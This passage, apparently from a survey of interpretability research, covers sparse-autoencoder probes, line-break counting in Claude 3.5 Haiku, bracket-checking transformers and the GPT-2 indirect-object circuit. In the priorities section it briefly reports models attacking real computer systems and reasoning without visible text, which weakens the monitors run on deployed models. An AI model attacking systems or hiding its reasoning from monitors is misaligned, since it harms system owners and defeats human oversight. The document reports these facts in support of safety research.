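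If features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might generalize better than one that uses all the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks and Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. They first compared the methods on ordinary data and chose the best one for each task on a separate validation set. The sparse-autoencoder probe won on only 14 tasks, and including it among the options slightly reduced the average score on the test data.

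Kantamneni and colleagues then changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes again did better than sparse-autoencoder probes. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the sparse-autoencoder probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For a third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Irrelevant features therefore seem to explain only a small part of why the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse.

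Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. They gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, partly because of this result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that indicate whether a model can recognize an answerable question. Ordinary probes did better than the features within each kind of question, and the features transferred inconsistently to new kinds.

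These comparisons are evidence against the hope that features are more stable than the activations they come from. They do not show that the features are meaningless, because an ordinary probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever a sparse autoencoder leaves in its error term. The probe therefore has an advantage even if every feature has a correct label.

Researchers can also take a sparse autoencoder beyond the kind of data it was fitted to without changing the text, by using it to interpret a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains why the resulting descriptions are misleading. Steering vectors differ from the activations that sparse autoencoders learn from, and they may contain a negative amount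 of a feature, which a sparse autoencoder cannot represent.

### How a model decides where to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that researchers can use a model's internals to predict its mistakes. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed width. The right place to start a new line depends on how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. The model receives tokens of different lengths rather than individual characters, so it has to calculate the character count.

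Gurnee and colleagues found families of features in which each feature is active over a range of counts. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. As the count rises, one feature takes over from another and the activations move along a smooth curve. The features divide the curve into overlapping pieces, so the curve is a simpler description than a list of features.

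The model also has to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified picture, both are points on a circle, at angles proportional to the number of characters. An attention head can compare the two points by calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the count equals the width. If the head first rotates one of the points by the angle for five characters, the cosine is largest when five characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads "twist" the curves in roughly this way, although the real curves are more complicated than a circle.

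The count has to begin at the previous line break, and the heads involved in counting normally attend to it. Gurnee and colleagues found that in listings of changes to computer code, some of these heads attended to "@@", which marks a new section of the listing. This suggested that putting "@@" into ordinary prose might disturb the count. When the researchers inserted the marker without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to it and the model became worse at predicting the line break. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings that make people misjudge a length.

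Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, cite the illusion as a case in which researchers tested a causal explanation by predicting a specific failure. The prediction came from attention patterns, which the original attribution graphs hold fixed. A graph for an ordinary line break would have fixed the heads' attention on the previous line break, so researchers could not have used it to predict the effect of "@@". Like Poisson's bright spot, the illusion is good evidence for the mechanism because it would otherwise be surprising. But it is only one kind of failure, and finding it doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds for other unusual inputs.

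Later work supports the mechanism in some settings. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to break lines at a fixed width. Its counting curve formed at about the time its predictions became accurate. Removing the part of the activations that held the count had no effect early in training but a growing effect as the curve developed.

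The same kind of curve does not appear for every quantity. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in three open models on four other tasks, such as tracking the depth of brackets and the size of numbers. They found it where a model can work out the quantity from individual tokens, but found more complicated or incoherent patterns where the model has to combine information from several positions or interpret the text's meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that a model's size does not by itself determine how well it breaks lines, and that automatically generated labels sometimes misdescribe the features for position.

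### Priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

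In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, researchers could study the network itself, without a substitute model or error terms, because the neurons already reproduce its output exactly. They would still have to check that each neuron's label holds on new text.

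Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes sparse autoencoders, one of the company's earlier tools, as valuable. But their output is hard to read, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns activations into ordinary text instead.

The new priorities require different things from an explanation. Anthropic's researchers increasingly investigate particular incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems. An account of one prompt may be enough to explain a past incident if interventions support it, but a monitor has to work on prompts that nobody has examined. Lindsey says that tools for translating activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

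## Bracket-checking networks: predicting the rule used on unseen inputs

It is hard to test whether an explanation of a large language model holds on new prompts, because nobody knows what rule the model is following. Small networks that check brackets are easier to study because the plausible rules are simple and the researcher chooses the training strings.

A string of round brackets is properly nested if every bracket has a partner and each closing bracket comes after the opening bracket it closes, as in `(()())`. To check this, we can keep a running count, called the depth, which goes up by one at each `(` and down by one at each `)`. In a nested string the depth never falls below zero, and it ends at zero. A network might instead learn to check only that the depth ends at zero, which means that the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules disagree about `())(()`:

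| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts this string because it has three brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the bracket at position 3 has nothing to close.

Li and colleagues excluded from their training data every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was not nested. Half of the remaining strings were nested and the other half had unequal numbers, so both rules classify all of them correctly. The exclusion had to be deliberate, because about 18% of random strings of 20 brackets have equal numbers and only one in eleven of those is nested. A network trained on random strings would soon have had enough examples to learn which rule was right.

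### Simplified copies of a network

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used a version of the task with 20 types of bracket. The network reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must have the same type as the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues scored predictions only for closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match.

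The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and were trained on bracket strings nested no more than 10 deep. They were always right on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, and almost always right on new patterns. On strings nested more than 10 deep, they were right about 75% of the time. The first head seemed to compute the depth at each position, and the second to use that depth to find the unmatched bracket.

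An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and another list called a key for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws on that position. Friedman and colleagues made copies of each network in which they simplified the second head in one of three ways:

- They collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the few directions in which these lists varied most, and discarded the other directions.
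- They sorted the same queries and keys into clusters, and replaced each list with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They made the head draw only on the best-matching position, instead of spreading its attention over several.

Researchers use the first two simplifications when they plot activations on a page or sort them into categories. They seldom run the simplified network on new inputs to see whether it still behaves like the original.

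The copy with only 4 of the 32 directions left made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Anyone who relied on this copy would have underestimated how well the network generalizes. The copy with all its attention on one position, which Friedman and colleagues made without using any training strings, matched the original on new patterns too. It did slightly better than the original on deeper strings, so anyone who relied on it there would have overestimated the network's performance.

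The copies with fewer directions or with clusters seem to have blurred the depth, but they preserved the distinction between odd and even positions. There is always an even number of brackets between an opening bracket and its partner, and when the copies attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the network uses extra directions to separate depths beyond 10. These directions would hardly vary in the training strings, so the first method would discard them. The unknown b in the pendulum formula caused the same problem. Collecting queries and keys from deeper strings might help, but a direction can matter for generalization and still vary too little for the method to keep it.

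The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the copy agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. It was lowest when they simplified a head that helps the network repeat words from earlier in the function. Agreement on repeated words then fell to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next. The test could not have shown that a copy generalizes better than the original, because it left out every character that the original got wrong.

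### Three groups of networks

Friedman and colleagues ran their copies on new strings to see where the copies failed. Li and colleagues asked whether a network's attention on familiar strings could be used to predict, without such a test, which rule it would follow on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings, each with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training unless they are useful.

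All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then gave each one 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of brackets but improper nesting. A network that follows the counting rule accepts all of these, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every new string | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
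| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Only three networks rejected every new string. Many others fell in between, though most with two layers leaned towards nesting.

Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, rejected about 55% of the new strings. They gave almost identical answers, which random guessing would not produce. They accepted a string if it began with `(` and rejected it if it began with `)`. The 55% follows from this rule. Half of all strings with equal numbers of `(` and `)` begin with `)`, and none of those is nested. Among strings of 20 brackets, one in eleven is nested, and leaving those out raises the share that begin with `)` from 1/2 to 11/20.

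These 18 networks can't have been using the same rule on familiar strings, because they scored over 99% there. The rule would have scored about 75%, since it accepts half of the strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. Weight decay seems to remove such leftovers. Many of the one-layer networks trained with it apparently went through a first-symbol phase, but all of them ended up counting. A researcher who explained one of the 18 from its accuracy on familiar strings would have had no reason to mention the first symbol.

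### Heads that track depth

Each network classifies a string at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how much attention each head gives each bracket from that marker. They say that a head tracks depth on a string if, for some threshold t, it gives at least t to every bracket with negative depth and less than t to all the others, or the other way round. In `())(()`, only position 3 has negative depth, so the head would have to give it either the most attention or the least. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths.

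No first-layer head met this definition. A first-layer key depends only on its own bracket and position, not on earlier brackets, so a head there has no access to the depth. This may be why no one-layer network learned the nesting rule.

Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. A negative-depth detector always favours brackets with negative depth. A sign-matching head favours them only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise favours brackets with non-negative depth. Of the networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only detectors and 8% had both.

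These labels come from familiar strings. A familiar string that reaches a negative depth can't be nested, so it must have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and therefore end at a nonzero depth. The new strings all end at depth zero, so the familiar data doesn't determine what a sign-matching head will do with them. A quarter of these heads became negative-depth detectors on the new strings. Overall, 23% of hierarchical heads stopped meeting the definition.

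The heads still predicted which rule a network used on new strings. Li and colleagues counted a network with two or three layers as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half of these strings. Of the networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96% followed the rule. Of all the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. Guessing would have accounted for some of the 96%, because most two-layer networks leaned towards nesting.

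Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other predictors, one that uses only the training settings and one that combines five attention statistics that ignore depth, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for identifying the nesting networks. In the last column, the tested networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that none of the others had.

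| Predictor | Unseen networks | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are available, knowing how a network was trained is more useful for predicting its rule than looking inside it. For new settings, attention is much more informative. But the statistics that ignore depth predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so prediction did not require Li and colleagues' interpretation of those heads. The interpretation is still useful because it suggested in advance which rule to expect, while a statistical method has to learn the connection from networks whose rule is already known.

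### Removing the attention patterns

To find out whether the networks use these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head draw equally on all the positions available to it. Networks with a negative-depth detector became worse at rejecting the new strings, as one would expect if the detector helps to implement the nesting rule. Networks with a sign-matching head became better at rejecting them, so these heads had worked against the rule, even though they were as strongly associated with it as the detectors were.

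A simple construction helps explain this. Each `(` has the value 1 and each `)` has the value −1. A first-layer head that attends equally to all the brackets so far computes the depth divided by the number of brackets, which is −1/3 at position 3 of `())(()`. The MLP can then turn negative numbers into 1 and all others into 0, so the six positions hold 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A second-layer head averages these values at the end of the string, and any result above zero means that the string isn't nested.

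| Positions the second head draws on | Average |
|---|---|
| All six equally | 1/6 |
| Only those with negative depth | 1 |
| Only those with depth zero or more | 0 |

A negative-depth detector strengthens the error signal, so making its attention equal across positions lowers the signal from 1 to 1/6. A sign-matching head hides the error, because the new strings end at depth zero and the head attends to positions where the depth is not negative. Making its attention equal raises the signal from 0 to 1/6. The trained networks may work differently, but neither type of head can sort positions by depth unless an earlier layer has computed the depth. A network that only counts needs the depth only at the end of the string, so a sign-matching head is evidence that the network has the information the nesting rule requires, even if the head itself hides the error.

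The construction also shows how a network can check nesting without any hierarchical head. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that equal attention is enough for the version of the task where the network predicts the next bracket, and that the attention pattern in one layer can be nearly random. When they trained networks in the ordinary way, most did not develop the tidy patterns that earlier studies reported. This could explain why about a third of Li and colleagues' nesting networks had no hierarchical head.

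Attention matters more in some bracket networks than in others. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy over long distances dropped sharply when the network could not attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. Probes could read the depth from the activations, but removing small parts of them had comparatively little effect.

The claim that some predictive heads work against the rule depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues found the opposite effects when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, equal attention tended to reduce nesting for both types. Some of the difference may come from the sign-matching heads that turn into detectors. Heads classified on the new strings also predict the nesting rule, so the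 result holds for them, but nobody could have identified those heads from familiar strings alone.

On familiar strings, equal attention lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. The size of this drop correlated only weakly with how much a network changed on the new strings (0.24, or about 6% of the variation). This may be partly because such small drops leave little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They conclude that an ablation's lack of effect on familiar inputs is only weak evidence that the removed part doesn't matter.

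### Networks that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. The networks had six layers and about 19 million weights, and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A typical training example turns "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", these are different words, so the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

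Li and colleagues checked each of the 79 networks for a head in the first three layers that, as the network begins the question, gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 networks. Having such a head predicted that a network would follow the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. This implies that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it.

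The label on this head is open to the objection that Lee and colleagues illustrated with the neuron for "doctor" or "male". In every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that looks for the first auxiliary would fit the definition equally well. A hierarchical head in a bracket network at least responds to something that counting does not require. The definition of the head in the question networks gives no reason to expect one rule over the other, and the evidence connecting the head to the rule is the correlation across the 79 networks.

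Ablation did not show what the head does. Replacing its attention with equal attention, or with its average pattern, changed the score on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and every network still scored perfectly on familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore present the bracket heads that work against their own rule as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

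### Prediction without a mechanism

In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already used the bracket task to argue that intervention is not the only basis for explaining a network's behaviour. Li and colleagues defend this view with instrumentalism, a position in the philosophy of science that judges a theory by its predictions and does not require the things it describes to be real. It opposes the realism that Saatsi and Vickers discuss in the case of Kirchhoff. Li and colleagues likewise treat hierarchical structure as part of their model of the networks, and do not claim to have found the mechanism. They compare their method to twin studies, which can tell geneticists a good deal without altering any genes. Editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes, and an ablation may do the same in a network.

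In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for causal evidence and distinguish three levels of claim, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations accompany refusals, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that the change has this effect on the prompts tested. The strongest claim is that the model would have refused one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

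They accept that a method can work without a causal account, but object that nobody can then say when it will stop working. An association between activations and behaviour may come from a third factor that affects both, and the association can disappear if new conditions alter that factor.

In the bracket networks, the training settings are an obvious third factor, because the number of layers and the weight decay affect both the heads and the rule. But they can't explain the whole association. Wherever the settings allowed a range of behaviour, networks with a hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule than others with the same number of layers and weight decay. The question networks all had the same settings. Still, the AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 for unseen settings. Joshi and colleagues warn about this kind of loss, and nobody could have predicted its size from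 the correlation alone.

Causal evidence from familiar inputs has the same limitation. The ablations on familiar strings were proper interventions, yet they would have led someone to conclude that attention hardly mattered. Joshi and colleagues would agree that such a result applies only to the inputs tested, and they ask for a further argument ruling out other mechanisms that would behave the same way on those inputs but differently elsewhere. Nobody has such an argument for the bracket networks, so the correlation was the better guide to the new strings. Causal evidence can do better when researchers know more about the mechanism. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of whether a model would answer unfamiliar inputs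 correctly.

Lee and colleagues judge that explanations based on attention fail the scientific standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictiveness. The bracket heads are a counterexample to the judgement about predictiveness, at least in small networks. They partly support the one about reproducibility, since nearly a quarter of the heads behaved differently on new strings.

### From many small networks to one large one

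The 96% figure describes a collection of networks, and Li and colleagues could calculate it only because they had trained many similar networks and tested them all on the new strings. Someone with a single large model can look for a head that seems to track sentence structure, but can't measure how often such a head goes with a particular rule without comparable models. Training dozens of large models would be very expensive. Small models could stand in for them, but the predictions became less reliable when only the number of layers or the weight decay changed, and moving from small models to a large one would probably make them even less reliable. Li and colleagues add that individual heads and random differences between training runs may both matter less in larger models.

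The researcher also needs to know which rules are possible. One-layer networks lack hierarchical heads, which fits their failure to learn nesting, but a researcher could not predict from this that some would count brackets and others would use only the first symbol. Li and colleagues discovered the first-symbol group by running the networks on new strings. Anyone with access to a large model can also run it on new inputs, so evidence from inside the model is most valuable for inputs that nobody has thought to try.

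Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested predictions about one model at a time. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, such as coding mistakes, edited the prompts, and measured whether each behaviour became more or less common. They then asked another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Predictors that could use a tool for reading the first model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, did no better than one that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually covered the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive until they are tested by intervention.

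Their data also suggest that a large collection of behaviours from one model could substitute for a population of models. They trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, each to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour. Both improved substantially at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, although the training data contained no hints. The models made these predictions from the transcript alone, without any account of their internal mechanisms.

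## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and inputs it was not built on

Li and colleagues could train as many bracket networks as they needed. Most research on circuits instead starts with one finished language model and one narrow task. The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the heads that complete sentences like this one:

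"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. The researchers made their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects and putting the two names in either order.

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2's logit for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

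### Twenty-six heads and a three-step algorithm

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The table describes what each group does in the example sentence.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark its position |
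| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Use these marks at the end of the sentence to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to a name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the ordinary name movers are missing |

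Wang and colleagues propose that together these heads carry out a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends to a chosen destination with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, then measured how far the logit difference fell. This led them first to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads that influence the name movers, and then to the heads that influence the S-inhibition heads.

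Further experiments showed that step 2 is a loose description. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by inserting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one. The other variable, t, is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped. The heads therefore mostly steer the name movers away from a place in the sentence.

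### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. This mean ablation removes information about which name occurs twice, but keeps information that all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness score.

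The researchers did not think faithfulness was enough. When they removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Yet a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers was about as faithful. For their second test, completeness, they therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit did better on minimality, a test of whether every head makes a difference. Each head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference in some situation.

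### Sentences in which both names are repeated

The algorithm gives no answer if both names occur twice, because step 2 removes them both. Wang and colleagues used this to look for sentences that the model would get wrong. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone whose name the model has to supply. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of such cases. The rate was only 0.4% when the middle sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's, so the extra length was not the cause. The algorithm therefore helped the researchers find what makes the task harder, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 still got most of the sentences right.

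In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on such sentences. In one set, they inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. In a second set, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary's name occurred three times. For these sentences, a version of the algorithm that removes only the most frequent name would answer "John". The table gives the average logit differences over 200 sentences of each kind.

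| Sentences | Algorithm's answer | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice, John twice | None | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | None, or John | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still favoured Mary, but the odds fell from about 33:1 to 8:1 and then to 3:1. The circuit hardly got worse, and on the third set it did far better than the model it was meant to explain.

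Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original sentences. At the second "Mary", the test replaces these heads' outputs with average values, so the later heads get no signal that Mary is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads can then only steer the name movers away from John, which happens to give the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the subject's second occurrence.

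One of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but gives more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may partly explain why the model usually gets these sentences right.

The fixed attention patterns in attribution graphs cause a similar problem. In both methods, the researcher supplies values that the network would otherwise compute, and on a new kind of input those values can contain part of the answer.

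### The same heads, a different algorithm

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuit that the full model uses on the new sentences. They restored 10 connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, adding them to the original 110 without adding any heads. The circuit's logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62, which is 77% of the full model's. For sentences with three Marys, they added 20 connections and reached 79%. When they repeated the search for name movers and S-inhibition heads on the new sentences, the same heads had the largest effects.

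This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the same components when both names are repeated, although the new circuits still fail to reproduce about a fifth of its logit difference. It is also evidence against the three-step algorithm as a description of what those components do. The S-inhibition heads receive marks from both repeated names and somehow favour one of them. Both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary comes first. One previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues suspect that it helps determine which name is favoured, but they leave the details to later work.

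The original sentences could not have distinguished the three-step algorithm from rival rules. Wang and colleagues define the task as choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. In every original sentence, that name is also the only one that occurs once, just as the counting and nesting rules agree on all the bracket networks' training strings. When both names are repeated, this last-clause rule still gives "Mary", but the three-step algorithm gives no answer. GPT-2's answers are closer to the last-clause rule, though if the model only followed that rule, its confidence would not fall each time Mary's name was repeated.

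Changes that keep the pattern of names seem to matter much less. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that with new places and objects, GPT-2's logit difference was 3.47 instead of 3.73, and the contributions of the main heads barely changed. But a single circuit may be too coarse to describe even the original sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt that a model completes correctly. These circuits cluster by prompt format, and sentences that begin "Mary and John" fall into different clusters from those that begin "John and Mary".

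### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% score also depends on measurement choices that have little to do with GPT-2. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measures the same circuit in several reasonable ways.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by overwriting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues overwrote individual connections at those positions, which matches the description better, the median score was well over 100%. Overwriting heads at every position, including those where they are part of the circuit, lowered the scores. Using values from a single other sentence instead of average values (resample ablation) also lowered them. The score rose with the number of sentences in the average and was higher for sentences that begin with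 the subject's name.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores, and that the percentages for some sentences are in the tens of thousands. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the calculation divides by the difference between them.

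Miller and colleagues argue that part of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the ablation helps to define the task. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that produce it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit can leave those components out. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its true algorithm was known. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input, and it belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

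A faithfulness score such as the 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the procedure used to test it. The scores are still useful for comparing circuits tested in the same way.

### Mistakes the circuit does not make

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a failure that occurs even on familiar kinds of sentence. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences generated from the usual templates. A perfect solver would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of these sentences and reproduce none of its mistakes, so we can learn very little about the mistakes from an average over all the sentences.

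Under mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. The circuit answered the other 84.8% of those correctly. Under resample ablation, the agreement figures were 91.2% and 40.6%. Circuits found by three automatic methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the model's errors under mean ablation, even though these methods are designed to find circuits that match the model's output, right or wrong.

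Circuits can be expected to reproduce a model's errors somewhat less well than its correct answers, because the model often chooses a wrong answer by a small margin that a slight disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers chosen by equally small margins. The gap narrowed on some other tasks, but circuits for the indirect-object task still reproduced correct answers better than errors.

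They then searched for heads at particular positions to add to the published circuit so that it would make the same mistakes as the model. They chose 63 additions to fit known errors, then tested them on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. With the additions, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the subject's name, with the same loss of agreement on correct answers, reproduced only 20%.

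Some of the added heads carry information about the object that changes hands, which the three-step algorithm leaves out. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced the information from the object's position with what the model would have computed for "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of these cases. They don't know which property of the object matters, but an algorithm that considers only names could not have predicted these errors.

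### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Someone who wants to rely on a language model may care less about a complete account of it than about knowing when its answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues tested whether an algorithm identified on familiar inputs can help people tell when the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs are wrong. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small.

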